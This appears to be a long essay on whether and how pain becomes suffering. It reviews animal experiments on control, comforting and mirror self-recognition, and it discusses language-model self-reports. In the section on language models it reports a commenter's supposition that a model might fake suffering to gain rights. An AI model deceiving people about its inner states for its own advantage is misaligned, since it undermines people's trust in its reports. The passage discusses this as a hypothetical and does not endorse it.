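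Her distress is hard to measure once she can no longer describe it. Feinstein and colleagues had an expert score Roger's face for signs of pain, such as a lowered brow and tightened eyelids, without knowing whether his hand was in warm or cold water. The expert saw pain only in the cold trials, so observers can detect pain from a face without words. But when Roger's face did show pain, it scored 2.5 out of 16 on average, about the same as a healthy man's, while his own ratings were near the maximum. If he had been unable to speak, observers judging by his face alone could have badly underestimated how much he minded.

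Dementia also damages attention, memory and emotion. If a patient did become less distressed, it would be hard to tell whether the cause was a weaker self-model or one of these other losses.

### The most telling evidence on each side

The strongest evidence against the self-model claim would be a person who has lost all sense of self and still suffers intensely. Psychedelic drugs and deep meditation can apparently produce this loss. Suppose volunteers in such a state found a painful heat unbearable and signalled this at the time, so that the evidence didn't depend on memory. Metzinger could object that anyone able to signal for help must still have some self-model. He could make that objection to any such result unless he and the researchers agreed beforehand on a test for whether the self-model was gone.

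The strongest evidence that suffering depends on a self-model would come from switching off only the bodily self-model in volunteers who are in pain, for a few minutes at a time and without telling them when. If the claim is correct, they should say each time that the pain is just as intense but no longer seems to be theirs, and that they don't mind it. The suffering should return when the self-model does. Attention, mood and expectation would have to stay the same throughout, or they could explain the result instead. Nobody yet knows how to do this. Even a successful experiment would test only adults, and suffering might not depend on a self-model in a newborn baby or a fox.

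## Whether lack of control turns pain into suffering

Brent and Edelman both connect suffering with being unable to do something about a pain, but they mean different kinds of inability. A person can be unable to stop the pain they have now, unable to prevent later pain, or convinced that they can do neither, and these can occur separately. A man with weekly migraines may have tablets that stop each one within minutes but can't prevent the next one. A woman whose doctor is putting her dislocated shoulder back can do nothing about the pain, but it will end in a minute and may never return. Someone with a curable headache may be sure that nothing will help.

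Edelman's claim is about the present pain, while Brent's definition is about later pain and, on its more plausible reading, what the sufferer expects. Most experiments on control are about the present pain, so they test the loop account only indirectly.

### Escapable and inescapable shock

The best-known experiments on control began by accident in a laboratory studying how dogs learn. As Maier and Seligman (1976) recount in *Learned Helplessness*, J. Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman found in 1967 that dogs given electric shocks they could neither escape nor avoid later failed to learn to escape shocks in a different place, where they only had to jump over a low barrier.

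The shocks might have harmed the dogs whether or not they could escape. To rule this out, Seligman and Steven Maier put dogs in pairs. One dog in each pair could end a shock by pressing a panel. Its partner received the same shocks at the same times but could do nothing to end them. A third group received no shocks. Only the dogs without control later failed to learn to jump the barrier. Dogs that first received escapable shocks still learned normally after a later session of inescapable ones.

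Maier and Seligman explained the failure by what the dogs had learned. An animal has control over a shock when some action changes the chance that the shock will end:

control = P(shock ends | action) − P(shock ends | no action)

Suppose a shock has a 20 per cent chance of ending within a second whether or not a dog presses a panel. Pressing is useless, even though relief sometimes follows it. Maier and Seligman thought that the dogs detected that their actions made no difference, expected this to continue and stopped trying. They called the result learned helplessness.

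Failing to jump a barrier is not the same as suffering. The original theory explained the failure purely as an effect of learning, and even predicted that dogs given food regardless of what they did would be slower to learn to work for food.

### The reversal

In 2016, Maier and Seligman reversed their theory. They now think that passivity is the unlearned, default response to prolonged aversive events, and that the brain detects control rather than its absence. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) describe the evidence in *From helplessness to controllability*. Most of it comes from male rats that could end tail shocks by turning a wheel.

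Shock excites serotonin-producing cells in the dorsal raphe nucleus, a small region of the brainstem. These cells release serotonin in regions that govern fear and escape, and after intense activity they remain oversensitive for a few days. This explains why the passivity wears off after two or three days. If the animals had learned that they were helpless, it would be expected to last longer. When a rat can end the shock by turning a wheel, part of its prefrontal cortex detects this control and inhibits the brainstem cells.

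Two experiments separated actual control from the brain's response to it. In one, researchers silenced the prefrontal cortex while rats could control the shocks. The rats learned to turn the wheel as quickly as usual, but later behaved as if the shocks had been inescapable. In the other, researchers activated the same region in rats that had no control, and these rats later escaped well. Female rats also learned to turn the wheel, but control did not protect them, apparently because they turned it out of habit. When researchers blocked one type of dopamine receptor in their prefrontal cortex, the females stopped relying on habit, and control then protected them too.

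The reversal is awkward for the loop account, in which the loop starts because the pain cannot be reduced. In the revised theory, an animal doesn't have to learn that it is helpless, because the harmful state starts with the pain and continues unless the brain detects control. Brent could reply that any prolonged pain starts a loop and that control breaks it. But suffering would then begin before any attempt to escape had failed, and the expectation of more pain would no longer start it.

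A default response also requires a much simpler mind than discovering that one is helpless. *Larval Zebrafish as a Model for Mechanistic Discovery in Mental Health* describes how zebrafish larvae 10 to 15 days old struggle against inescapable shock and then become immobile. The larvae seem unlikely to be picturing their own future pain, so either their immobility is not a sign of suffering, or suffering requires only a very simple model of oneself.

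The first possibility is serious, because these experiments measure what animals do later, not how bad the shock was at the time. Control also leaves some after-effects unchanged. Whether or not rats had been able to end the shocks, they lost some of their preference for sugar water and ran less on their wheels, and their stress hormones rose just as much. Baratta and colleagues conclude that controllable stress is not simply less aversive. Researchers often treat a loss of interest in sugar water as a sign that an animal enjoys things less. If that is a better sign of misery than failing to escape, control may have done little to reduce the rats' misery.

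### Believing that one has control

Human volunteers can say how a pain feels, and researchers can change what volunteers believe about it without changing the painful stimulus. In one experiment, researchers told 16 volunteers that on some trials a quick, correct movement of a joystick would shorten a burst of painful heat from five seconds to two. On other trials, the volunteers knew the joystick would do nothing. They never had any control, because the researchers had fixed the number of long and short bursts in advance.

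Salomons, Johnstone and colleagues (2004), in *Perceived controllability modulates the neural response to pain*, found that the same heat produced less activity in the anterior cingulate, insular and secondary somatosensory cortices when volunteers believed they could control it. But they rated the pain almost the same, at an average of 7.20 out of 10 with apparent control and 7.19 without, according to Salomons, Johnstone and colleagues (2007), in *Individual Differences in the Effects of Perceived Controllability on Pain Perception*. The volunteers rated only their pain, so they might have suffered less without the ratings showing it.

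*Neural Emotion Regulation Circuitry Underlying Anxiolytic Effects of Perceived Control over Pain* (Salomons, Nusslock and colleagues, 2014) describes a later experiment that also measured anxiety. The researchers gave 52 volunteers the same 50 bursts of heat. They led 23 of them to believe they had found a button sequence that shortened the heat, and told the other 29 that they had failed every time. Anxiety fell from 33.1 to 29.1 points in the first group and rose from 31.5 to 34.6 in the second, leaving a large gap of about 0.9 standard deviations. But ratings of pain intensity rose more in the group that felt in control, and ratings of unpleasantness changed by similar amounts in both groups. The researchers suspect that the second group felt less pain because they were still busy searching for the right buttons.

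Neither experiment included a question about suffering. In *Impact of controllability on pain and suffering*, Löffler, Kamping and colleagues (2018) asked volunteers about their suffering and let them decide what the word meant. Needles in the upper back delivered painful electric pulses. On half the trials, the volunteers could stop the pulses by pressing a button, and were told to do so when the pain became intolerable. On the rest, a computer stopped the pulses after a similar length of time.

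Löffler (2018), in *Cognitive and affective mechanisms of pain modulation*, a doctoral thesis, gives the full results:

| Average rating out of 100 | First sample (26 people), with control | First sample, without control | Second sample (25 people), with control | Second sample, without control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensity | 59.5 | 57.9 | 62.3 | 59.8 |
| Unpleasantness | 66.7 | 65.0 | 62.1 | 57.9 |
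| Suffering | 32.4 | 37.4 | 30.2 | 31.3 |

In the first sample, control reduced suffering without reducing the pain's intensity or unpleasantness, as expected if lack of control turns pain into suffering. Suffering ratings fell by an average of five points. The effect size was 0.67 when this drop was divided by the standard deviation of people's changes in rating, but only about 0.2 when divided by the standard deviation of the ratings themselves.

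In the second sample, the drop almost disappeared. The researchers had changed the word that announced the controllable trials from "self" to "button press", and they concluded that control helps only when people feel personally involved. This is possible, but the difference between the samples was not statistically significant, so the effect may have been small in both or absent from both. The volunteers also rated their suffering by moving a circle representing the pain towards or away from one representing themselves. Control made no difference to this measure in either sample.

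Control usually makes pain more predictable as well. Volunteers who held the button knew when the pulses would stop, unlike those waiting for the computer. In *Controllability changes pain perception by increasing the precision of expectations*, Habermann and Büchel (2025) separated control from predictability by letting people choose the strength of a burst of heat, telling them what it would be, or leaving them to find out. They tested 54 people and then another 59. The second group rated strong heat as slightly more painful when they had chosen it than when they had only been told about it (68.7 against 67.2 out of 100), and weak heat as slightly less painful (9.4 against 12.2). Habermann and Büchel think that control makes people's expectations more precise, which pulls their ratings towards the pain they expect.

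This may help explain why earlier results conflict. *Helplessness and perceived pain intensity*, for example, found that healthy young men reported more pain and more helplessness after shocks they could not control. In the pilot study *Dissociable Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Modulation of Pain and Anxiety*, control made pain slightly milder for some people and worse for others.

Losing control of a pain may matter more than never having controlled it. Löffler describes an experiment by Crombez and colleagues in which people who lost control of a pain feared it more than people who had never had control. They also did worse at a second task, but did not find the pain more unpleasant. *The Science and Social Validity of Companion Animal Welfare* adds that when the researchers blocked people's attempts to avoid the pain, those people tried harder and narrowed their attention to avoiding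 it. This resembles the loop that Brent describes and the start of Minsky's cascade.

### Catastrophizing

Outside the laboratory, pain catastrophizing is the nearest thing to a measured loop. It is an exaggerated negative way of thinking about a pain that one has or expects. Psychologists measure it with a 13-item questionnaire, with each item scored from 0 to 4, that covers three habits of thought. *The Arabic Version of the Faces Pain Scale-Revised* gives an example of each from the children's version. Rumination is dwelling on the pain ("I cannot keep it out of my mind"). Magnification is exaggerating its threat ("I am afraid that pain will get worse"). Helplessness is believing one can't do anything about it ("There is nothing I can do to reduce pain").

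A patient who agreed strongly with all three would fit the loop account well, and one who also saw rumination as useful would fit it even better. *Understanding Pain Catastrophizing*, a 2020 review, reports that many patients with high scores believe rumination helps them solve problems and prepare for threats, although they also feel unable to control it. Like the patient with toothache, they repeat the loop because they are still trying to find a way to escape the pain.

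*Pain Catastrophizing*, a 2024 review, calls catastrophizing a strong predictor of pain intensity and disability in many groups of patients. Its three parts are rumination, magnification and helplessness, and helplessness seems to be the most important. In *Brain system segregation and pain catastrophizing in chronic pain progression*, only helplessness predicted a greater impact of pain over time. *The Helplessness Dimension of Pain Catastrophizing* studied 491 patients who had chronic pain and a history of trauma. Helplessness, but not rumination or magnification, accounted for part of the link between their symptoms of post-traumatic stress and their pain and depression.

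These results support the idea that people's pain gets worse when they believe they cannot reduce it. They give less support to the loop, because rumination is the part of the questionnaire most like a loop. But the three habits tend to occur together, so a statistical comparison can easily hide the contribution of one of them.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. *Pain catastrophizing in rheumatic diseases* describes catastrophizing as something that can increase distress and sensitivity to pain. But people whose pain is severe and resists treatment have good reason to think that nothing helps, so the pain could be causing the helplessness. Following patients over time only partly resolves this, because patients may sense their illness getting worse before their scores change. The 2020 review found that few studies had looked at the direct link between rumination and chronic pain.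 A better test would be to give patients a treatment that reduced only helplessness and see whether they then suffered less from the same pain.

### Four difficult cases

Ordinary examples can test the claim about control more severely than experiments can, because they include pains that no researcher could ethically cause.

| Case | Can the person stop the pain now? | Can they prevent later pain? | Do they suffer? |
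|---|---|---|---|
| A dislocated shoulder put back without anaesthetic | No | No more is coming | Yes, for a minute |
| A tattoo | Yes | Yes | Usually very little |
| A hunger strike | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Incurable pain, calmly accepted | No | No | Little or not at all |

The woman with the dislocated shoulder suffers although she expects no pain after the next minute. A supporter of the loop account could reply that she cannot prevent the pain of the next few seconds, which are also in the future. This reply explains her case, but it makes "cannot prevent future pain" mean little more than "cannot stop the pain". The account must then explain why some people suffer from pain they can stop.

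A tattoo customer can ask the artist to stop at any time, which seems to support the claim about control, but the customer also chose the pain and wants the result. Suppose two men receive the same painful knee injection, which the doctor cannot safely interrupt. One asked for it and the other is having it against his will. If the first man minds the pain less, control over it can't be the reason, because neither man can have the injection stopped once the needle is in.

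Hunger is a pain by Brent's definition, and a hunger striker could end hers by eating, yet after three weeks she is surely suffering. One could say that she isn't really free to eat, because eating would mean giving up her cause. This reply has some merit, since it would be perverse to say that a prisoner has control over his pain just because his torturers will stop if he betrays his friends. Perhaps the control that matters is being able to stop a pain without giving up something one is unwilling to lose.

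Löffler's volunteers are a problem for this version too. They could stop the pain and lose almost nothing, as Roger could in the iced water, yet they still rated their suffering at about 30 out of 100. Some of them may have felt they ought to hold on for the researchers' sake, but this is unlikely to explain all their suffering.

In the last case, a man knows his pain is incurable and has stopped fighting it. *Invisible, Uncontrollable, Unpredictable*, a study of women with Sjögren syndrome, cites evidence that people who accept their pain pay less attention to it and are less anxious, depressed and disabled. That may be because milder pain is easier to accept. But the joystick experiment suggests that how people cope matters even when the heat is the same. Some volunteers had more activity in one part of the prefrontal cortex while they waited for heat they couldn't control, and they tended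 to find that heat less painful relative to the heat they thought they could control. These volunteers also tended to cope with stress by acceptance or denial.

The man arguably has control over his attitude, if not over his pain, and psychologists sometimes call this cognitive control. But if every way of suffering less counts as control, the claim that people suffer only when they lack control becomes true by definition.

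### How much control matters

Lack of control is neither necessary nor sufficient for suffering. A hunger striker could end the pain by eating but still suffers, while a man who accepts pain he can't control hardly suffers. Both know whether they have control, so believing that one lacks control is neither necessary nor sufficient either.

Lack of control seems to make suffering worse, mainly by adding fear and anxiety. The measured effect on suffering itself is small, at five points, and uncertain, but the experiments may underestimate it. They used pains that lasted seconds, and even participants who couldn't control the pain were free to leave the experiment. A patient facing thirty years of back pain has no such option, so the effect on their suffering is probably larger.

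Supporters of the loop account can accommodate this result if they drop the requirement that the system be unable to reduce its pain, and say only that suffering is the loop. Lack of control would then be a common cause of loops, perhaps because it keeps the pain going or raises the gain. The hunger striker, for example, would suffer because she can't stop thinking about food. But supporters could no longer use the account to predict when a loop will start. Without an independent way to detect loops, they could explain any case by saying that a loop was present or absent.

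## Comforting, mirrors and self-reports as signs of suffering

Brent proposed two outward signs that an animal can suffer and not merely feel pain: comforting others in distress and recognising itself in a mirror. A reliable sign would give supporters of the loop account some evidence of loops that doesn't depend on their theory. In the LessWrong post on whether neural networks can suffer, Marius Hobbhahn and a co-author trained in neuroscience suggested signs based mainly on the text that the networks produce about themselves.

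### Voles that groom their partners

Brent thinks an animal that tries to comfort others that have sensations like its own probably suffers, and that comforting members of another species is further evidence of this. Brent doesn't explain why, but the idea may be that an animal needs a model of distress to recognise it in others, and could apply the same model to itself.

Biologists had seen consoling in only a few kinds of animal, including great apes, dogs, crows and elephants, and some thought it might require an advanced mind. In 2016 the neuroscientist James Burkett and colleagues reported it in the prairie vole, a small rodent that lives in pairs. They separated two cagemates for 24 minutes, during which one either sat alone or received five light shocks to the feet, each with a tone. When the voles were reunited, the other vole, which hadn't seen the shocks, groomed its partner sooner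 and for longer if the partner had been shocked.

The grooming also helped the shocked voles. Those that rested alone for five minutes were more anxious than usual in a raised maze, but those that spent that time with their partner were not. The voles did not console strangers, and they did not groom more after a separation without shocks. Meadow voles, a closely related species that doesn't form pairs, groomed shocked and unshocked companions equally.

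The experiment also suggests how an animal could comfort another without a self-model. The onlooker's stress hormones rose in step with its partner's when a clear barrier with holes separated the pair, but not when the two could touch. So a vole may catch its partner's stress and relieve both of them by grooming, without having to represent itself as stressed. Burkett and his colleagues concluded that consoling does not require advanced cognitive capacities.

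They also found that, although both voles were stressed, only the onlooker groomed its partner more after the reunion. They took this as a sign that voles distinguish their own stress from another's. But the shocked vole might smell different, and that alone would be enough to prompt the onlooker to groom it.

Geng, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Hypothalamic-amygdala gating of caregiving-like prosocial behavior in mice* that mice groom cagemates in pain and lick their injuries, that the onlooker's own matching stress prompts this, and that the behaviour is rewarding. In experiments described in UCLA Health's *Study in mice reveals the brain circuits behind why we help others*, the mice that spent the most time caring for pups also spent the most time comforting stressed adults. Silencing brain cells that had been active around pups made the mice comfort adults less. Comforting may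 therefore have evolved from parental care, which many animals provide without any obvious need for a model of their own suffering.

### Mice that tend unconscious companions

Three teams reported in early 2025 that mice try to rouse unconscious companions. *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes what mice did when placed with an anaesthetised cagemate. They sniffed and groomed it and licked its eyes, but most of all they pulled its tongue with their teeth. Anaesthetised mice that had a companion recovered sooner than those left alone. When the researchers did the pinching, a pinch to the tongue also sped up recovery, but a pinch to a paw or the back did not.

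Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reported similar behaviour in *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents*. Scientific American's *Mouse-to-Mouse Resuscitation* reports that when this team put an object in an unconscious mouse's mouth, its companion usually removed it. In the third study, *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, Sun, Wu and Hong found that grooming around the face and mouth also hastened recovery.

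An unconscious mouse is not in distress, so these experiments bear less directly on Brent's sign than the vole experiment does. It is also unclear what the mice are trying to do. The neuroscientist Peggy Mason thinks they are only curious. In that case, any benefit to the unconscious mouse would not be help, just as Mason wouldn't be helping a stranger who picked up $20 she had dropped in the street. Zhang's team tested the curiosity explanation by repeating the experiment over five days (Lambert 2025, *Lab mice may give 'first aid' to unconscious mates*). The behaviour increased slightly, whereas curiosity should have worn off. Mason replied that this might take more than five days.

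Arakawa (2025), in *Interpreting mouse’s intention from analysis of prosocial behavior*, found a flaw in the same team's design. The researchers laid the unconscious and dead mice on their backs but the sleeping mice on their bellies. Mice rarely lie on their backs, so the odd position and open mouth might be enough to prompt grooming, and grooming an open mouth could pull out the tongue. Arakawa adds that mice sometimes eat one another, and that anyone who sees a wish to rescue in the grooming should be ready to see murderous intent in the cannibalism.

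Burkett, who had no part in the mouse studies, thinks they show more than curiosity but agrees that they don't establish an intention to help. *Distinct oxytocin signaling pathways synergistically mediate rescue-like behavior in mice* (2025) reports that the onlookers are distressed and that their distress prompts the rescue. If so, the mice resemble the voles, and their behaviour is no better evidence of a self-model than the voles' behaviour is.

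### When comforting misleads

*Targeted treatment of injured nestmates with antimicrobial compounds in an ant society* describes a species whose workers detect infected wounds, apparently by a change in the chemicals on the injured ant's body, and treat them with antibiotic secretions, which cuts deaths among infected ants by 90 per cent. In *Ants, Cataglyphis cursor, Use Precisely Directed Rescue Behavior to Free Entrapped Relatives*, ants bit at the nylon thread holding a nestmate. A chemical call for help could trigger digging and pulling, but it is hard to see how it could guide an ant to the thread. Few people would conclude that these ants model their own suffering. One could object that treating a wound isn't comforting, but neither is pulling an unconscious mouse's tongue.

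Chatbots are a clearer false positive. Brent counts comforting members of another species as a further sign of suffering, and chatbots write consoling messages to distressed people every day. Their training explains this without any suffering on their part.

Looking for comforting also misses animals that probably suffer. Prairie voles and meadow voles are close relatives, and it would be surprising if only the species that lives in pairs could suffer. Most macaques don't console one another either. Octopuses live mostly alone, so they rarely have the chance to comfort one another. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* describes an experiment in which octopuses groomed an arm that researchers had injected with acid, avoided the chamber where this had happened, and came to prefer a chamber where they had received a local anaesthetic. The experiment lacked an important control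 group, which would have received acid and then salt water instead of the anaesthetic. But *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* lists several tests of this kind, such as whether an animal will take a painkiller or give something up to get one, that work just as well for solitary animals as for social ones.

One LessWrong commenter went further than Brent and claimed that suffering appears only in social animals capable of care. If so, every apparent false negative would be a correct result, but the commenter gave no evidence for the claim.

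### The mirror test and the cleaner wrasse

In the mark test, a researcher secretly marks an animal's body where it can see the mark only in a mirror. The animal passes if it looks in the mirror and then touches the mark on itself. According to *Robot in the mirror* (2020), researchers developed the test independently for chimpanzees and for human infants. The psychologist Gordon Gallup introduced the chimpanzee version. In *Self-Recognition in Animals* (2020), Gallup and Anderson maintain that only humans and some great apes have clearly passed.

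The most disputed candidate is the cleaner wrasse, a small reef fish that eats parasites off other fish. *If a fish can pass the mark test, what are the implications*, the first paper on the subject, explains that the wrasse is a good choice because it notices small spots and naturally bites parasites. A fish acting on instinct would therefore bite the mirror and fail. Three of the first four wrasse passed.

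Kohda, Sogawa and colleagues (2022), in *Further evidence for the capacity of mirror self-recognition in cleaner fish*, then tested 14 more. They injected a brown mark, which resembled a parasite, under the skin of each fish's throat. All 14 fish scraped their throats when they could see a mirror, and none did when they couldn't. By comparison, only about 40 per cent of 97 chimpanzees have passed. The researchers also tested several other explanations:

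| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The mark itches | Inject it deeper, so that the fish can feel it | Fish scraped with or without a mirror, unlike those with the usual mark |
| Any mark prompts scraping | Use blue and green marks | None of 6 fish scraped |
| Seeing a parasite on any fish prompts scraping | Let marked fish see each other through glass | None of 6 fish scraped |
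| The fish has only learned that the "other fish" in one place is harmless | Move the mirror | None of 6 fish became aggressive again |

Gallup suggested to National Geographic that the wrasse may instead take its reflection for another fish and scrape its own throat to draw that fish's attention to the parasite. The test with the glass counts against this, because a wrasse facing a real fish with a mark on its throat had the same reason to signal and did not. In *Fish, mirrors, and a gradualist perspective on self-awareness*, a response to the first experiment, the primatologist Frans de Waal pointed out that it was hard to tell whether the fish were looking at themselves.

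Results from fish that had never seen a mirror are harder to interpret. Gallup and Anderson hold that such animals should not pass the mirror test straight away, but five of nine scraped their throats within two hours. In 2022 the researchers expected sceptics to count this against them. Sogawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2025) got a similar result with six of nine fish in *Rapid self-recognition ability in the cleaner fish*, and presented it as evidence that wrasse are self-aware before they ever see a mirror. This interpretation has some support, because most of the fish first attacked the reflection, then made odd movements in front of it as if testing whether it would copy them, and only then began scraping. Still, the quick scraping seemed a problem in the first paper and a discovery in the second, so it is not strong evidence either way.

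Photographs provide better evidence, since a fish can't recognise itself in a still picture by checking whether the image moves when it does. Kohda, Sogawa and Bshary (2025), in *On the mirror test and the evolutionary origin of self-awareness in vertebrates*, review experiments in which wrasse that knew their reflection attacked photographs of strangers but not of themselves. When the researchers combined one fish's head with another's body, whether the wrasse attacked depended on the face. Wrasse also scraped their throats after seeing a photograph of themselves with a brown mark, but not after seeing a marked stranger. *Cleaner fish recognize self in a mirror via self-face recognition like humans* reports that all ten fish also passed the ordinary mark test. These results make a good case that wrasse recognise their own appearance. However, one group in Osaka led all this work, and Gallup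 and Anderson ask for confirmation by other laboratories.

### Recognising a body and modelling a state

Even if the wrasse recognises itself, it may not have the kind of self-model that the loop account requires. Kohda and colleagues distinguish public self-awareness, which concerns how one looks and behaves, from private self-awareness, which concerns emotions, sensations and goals. They argue that wrasse have the private kind because they have a mental image of their own face. But although the image is private, it represents something others can see, and an animal could remember its face perfectly without ever representing its own pain. Kobayashi, Kohda and colleagues (2024) found in *Cleaner fish with mirror self-recognition capacity precisely realize their body size* that wrasse also have a mental image of their size, which is again a fact about the body.

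The loop account requires more than this, because the creature has to represent itself as still in pain later. Gallup thinks animals that pass the mirror test can represent themselves in the past and future. If he were right, passing the mirror test would be a fairly good sign of the self-model Brent has in mind. Kohda and colleagues reply that each such ability needs its own test, though they mention some evidence that wrasse remember particular events.

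On Metzinger's account, suffering requires only a minimal self, which an animal can have without knowing what it looks like. The mirror test is therefore far too strict a test of suffering on his account, and it measures the wrong thing on Brent's.

A system could pass the mirror test without suffering. *Self-recognition in conversational agents* (2020) describes a robot that learned the statistical relation between its motor commands and the movements it saw, and used this to pick itself out in a mirror. The robot's designers suggested that the test may only measure how well a system adapts to a new kind of visual feedback.

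False negatives are common in the mirror test. The wrasse would have failed if the researchers had used only blue or green marks. Gorillas usually fail, perhaps because they avoid looking at one another's faces, and dogs show more interest in smells than in reflections. Human infants understand their own movements long before they pass. Nobody thinks that the 60 per cent of chimpanzees that fail are unable to suffer.

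### What language models report about themselves

Hobbhahn and his co-author were considering GPT-3, which could only produce text. They compared it to a patient with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but can barely communicate. They thought a model begging its users for help, whatever they had typed, would be strong evidence of suffering. They knew of no such case, and took this as a sign that GPT-3 was at least not in constant pain.

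They also suggested asking a model many differently worded questions, such as "Can you suffer?" and "If somebody hurt you, would you be in pain?" Random answers would be some evidence against suffering, though they admitted that a cat can presumably suffer without any consistent concept of it. Third, they proposed giving the model PANAS, a standard questionnaire on which people rate their positive and negative feelings. It is reliable in humans and would allow a direct comparison with them. A commenter warned that its positive scale measures energy more than happiness, but the negative scale is the relevant one for suffering.

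They had not tried any of this on GPT-3, and they thought the networks of the time probably did not suffer. One of their reasons was that predicting the next word is a simple task with constant feedback, whereas suffering might develop in systems that act in a complicated world and are seldom rewarded. That reason is weaker now that developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models on long tasks.

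Another commenter objected that GPT-3's answers would only reveal whether it "thinks humans think GPT-3 suffers". A model might also fake suffering to gain rights. One of the post's authors replied that deception requires more assumptions than the explanation that a system reports suffering because it suffers. But imitation is an even simpler explanation and involves no deception. Language models learn from text in which people plead for help, describe their pain consistently and fill in questionnaires, so a model could do all three without feeling anything.

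Excited behaviour is better evidence of excitement in a dog than in a language model. *Why is animal consciousness controversial?* (Birch, 2025) is a dialogue between three characters. The sceptic cites a patient who reported seeing nothing but walked down a corridor avoiding every obstacle. If people can do that without conscious vision, the sceptic argues, an animal's behaviour may not show consciousness either. The moderate replies that excitement is still the best explanation of a dog's excited behaviour, because otherwise there would be a strange and unexplained gulf between dogs and people. For language models, the gulf has an explanation, because they, unlike dogs, learned to sound excited from millions of descriptions of excitement.

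Denials are no more reliable, because developers train models in how to talk about themselves, and a model that calmly denies having feelings may only be repeating what it learned. Some part of a model might also suffer while the part that produces the text has no access to that suffering. One writer illustrates this with a programmer, Sam, who builds a device that gives whatever answers please its users. If a user asks how Sam feels, the device will give a fluent answer that has nothing to do with Sam's feelings.

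Some researchers have tried to rule out imitation by changing a model's internal state and checking whether its reports change too. In 2025 Jack Lindsey, of the AI company Anthropic, recorded the pattern of activity that a concept such as shouting produces inside a model. Lindsey then added this pattern while the model was doing something else and asked whether it noticed an injected thought. The best model tested, Claude Opus 4.1, detected and named the concept about 20 per cent of the time. Imitation can't easily explain these successes, because nothing in the conversation or the training text reveals which concept was injected. They show that a model's reports sometimes depend on its internal states and describe them correctly, but not that any of those states feels like something. A method that succeeds so rarely is also a poor guide to a model's welfare.

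Also in 2025, Cameron Berg and two colleagues found that a Llama model claimed to have experiences more often when they suppressed features associated with deception and role-play, and less often when they strengthened them. This could mean that models usually conceal their experiences. It could also mean that a model trained on human writing associates sincerity with claiming to be conscious, whether or not it is, because almost everyone who writes sincerely about their own mind is conscious.

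In a similar experiment on suffering, researchers would have to strengthen and weaken a painful state and see whether the reports changed with it. They would first need to know which state was painful, and they can't use the reports to identify it without assuming what the experiment is meant to test. On the loop account, they could instead look inside the model for a prediction of its own future errors that feeds back into its present state. But the thermostat that predicts its own cold has such a loop too, so finding one would not convince anyone who doubts that the thermostat suffers.

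## How much suffering counts

Suppose hens feel pain but cannot suffer, as the loop account implies if they have no self-model. People who keep or eat hens would still need to know how much that pain matters. They might accept any of three claims:

- Exclusion: pain without suffering does not matter morally.
- Discount: it matters, but less than the same pain in a creature that can suffer.
- Extra harm: the same pain matters equally in any creature, but creatures that model themselves have more to suffer from.

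The discount view and the extra-harm view can both lead someone to help an injured child before an injured hen, but for different reasons. Imagine that a woman and a fox each tread on a nail. For the first half-second, the woman has no time to worry about infection or missing work. On the extra-harm view, her pain and the fox's have counted equally so far, whereas on the discount view the fox's pain already counts for less, simply because foxes can't suffer.

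### The missing moral premise

Brent rejects exclusion, holding that all pain is bad. Brent also thinks social mammals add layers to each pain, which is a clear case of extra harm. Minsky's account also fits extra harm, because a mind with more plans has more for pain to disrupt. Metzinger comes closest to exclusion, since he wants to minimise suffering and thinks nothing without a conscious self-model can suffer. Massin and Carruthers both give reasons to reject exclusion. Massin thinks pain is bad before anyone reacts to it, and Carruthers thinks an animal's pain can merit sympathy even if it isn't conscious.

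A definition of suffering cannot establish any of the three claims by itself. The argument that hens' pain doesn't matter because suffering is a loop and hens cannot loop also needs the premise that only suffering matters. That premise sounds obvious because people ordinarily use "suffering" for almost anything that is bad to go through. Under the proposed definition, it means that only looping pain matters, which is much less obvious. Discount also needs a moral premise, that a self-model makes a creature's pain count for more. Extra harm needs the premise that equal pains count equally and further harms add to them, which fewer people would dispute.

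Exclusion is hard to accept for unpleasant pains. The woman with the kidney stone, who knows her injection will work in ten minutes, isn't suffering on the loop account, but hardly anyone would say her ten minutes of agony don't matter. Exclusion is more plausible for pains that aren't unpleasant, such as what R. M. Hare felt when he drew a needle across his skin, or for the thermostat's cold readings, which count as pain only on a very broad definition. So anyone who says that "mere pain" doesn't matter should explain whether the term includes unpleasant pain.

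### What a self-model can add

Rethink Priorities (2020) reviewed reasons to think that some species have more intense good and bad experiences than others. Several concern memory and foresight. Peter Singer argues that a human dying of cancer is likely to suffer more than a mouse, because the human anticipates more, remembers in more detail and knows more about what is happening. The neuroscientist Gregory Berns adds that an animal aware of its own suffering may also fear its own death.

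Some evidence suggests that thoughts can make the pain itself worse. Anxiety about a coming stress can make people more sensitive to pain. People also judge pain to be more severe when they think it is unjust, although researchers haven't established which causes which. A man whose employer ignored a faulty ladder may find his broken wrist harder to bear than if he had slipped on ice.

Depression may add the most harm. Graham, Higuera and Lora (2011) estimated that severe depression reduces people's wellbeing by about 80 per cent, nearly twice the loss from extreme pain, though with wide margins of error. If only creatures with a rich self-model could become depressed, that would be strong evidence that they can suffer extra harm. But some signs of depression appear in very simple animals. After several days of vibrations they could not control, fruit flies ate much less of a sweet food they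 normally like. Researchers have even reported something like learned helplessness in a single cockroach leg connected to one cluster of nerve cells and no brain. Nobody would call the leg depressed, so these signs alone can't show which animals have the part of depression that makes it so bad for people.

### Pain as a call for help

Human pain might also be worse for a reason unrelated to reflection. In *The pain of altruism*, Finlay and Syal (2014) develop Finlay's idea that human pain grew because humans can ask for help. They suggest that many things hurt people but not other primates.

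Finlay and Syal's main example is childbirth. People usually explain its pain by the baby's large head and a pelvis adapted for walking. A passage quoted in *Is pain just a signal to enlist altruists?* says that the presence of helpers distinguishes human birth from ape and monkey birth better than its difficulty does. Finlay and Syal hypothesise that labour became agonising because women in agony sought help, which made them and their babies more likely to live. The University of Cambridge's *Altruism and Pain* notes that the argument extends to animals that people have selectively bred, so domestic animals might feel more pain than their wild relatives.

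By the same logic, Rob Bensinger would expect other animals to suffer more if they are more social and better at communicating their needs. But he also thinks language may make humans a special case. A man who says he has agonizing back pain has to keep his story consistent for weeks to people who may doubt him, while a monkey only has to shriek louder. The man can do this most reliably if he really is in agony. If so, some human suffering would depend on the ability to describe oneself, which few if any other animals have.

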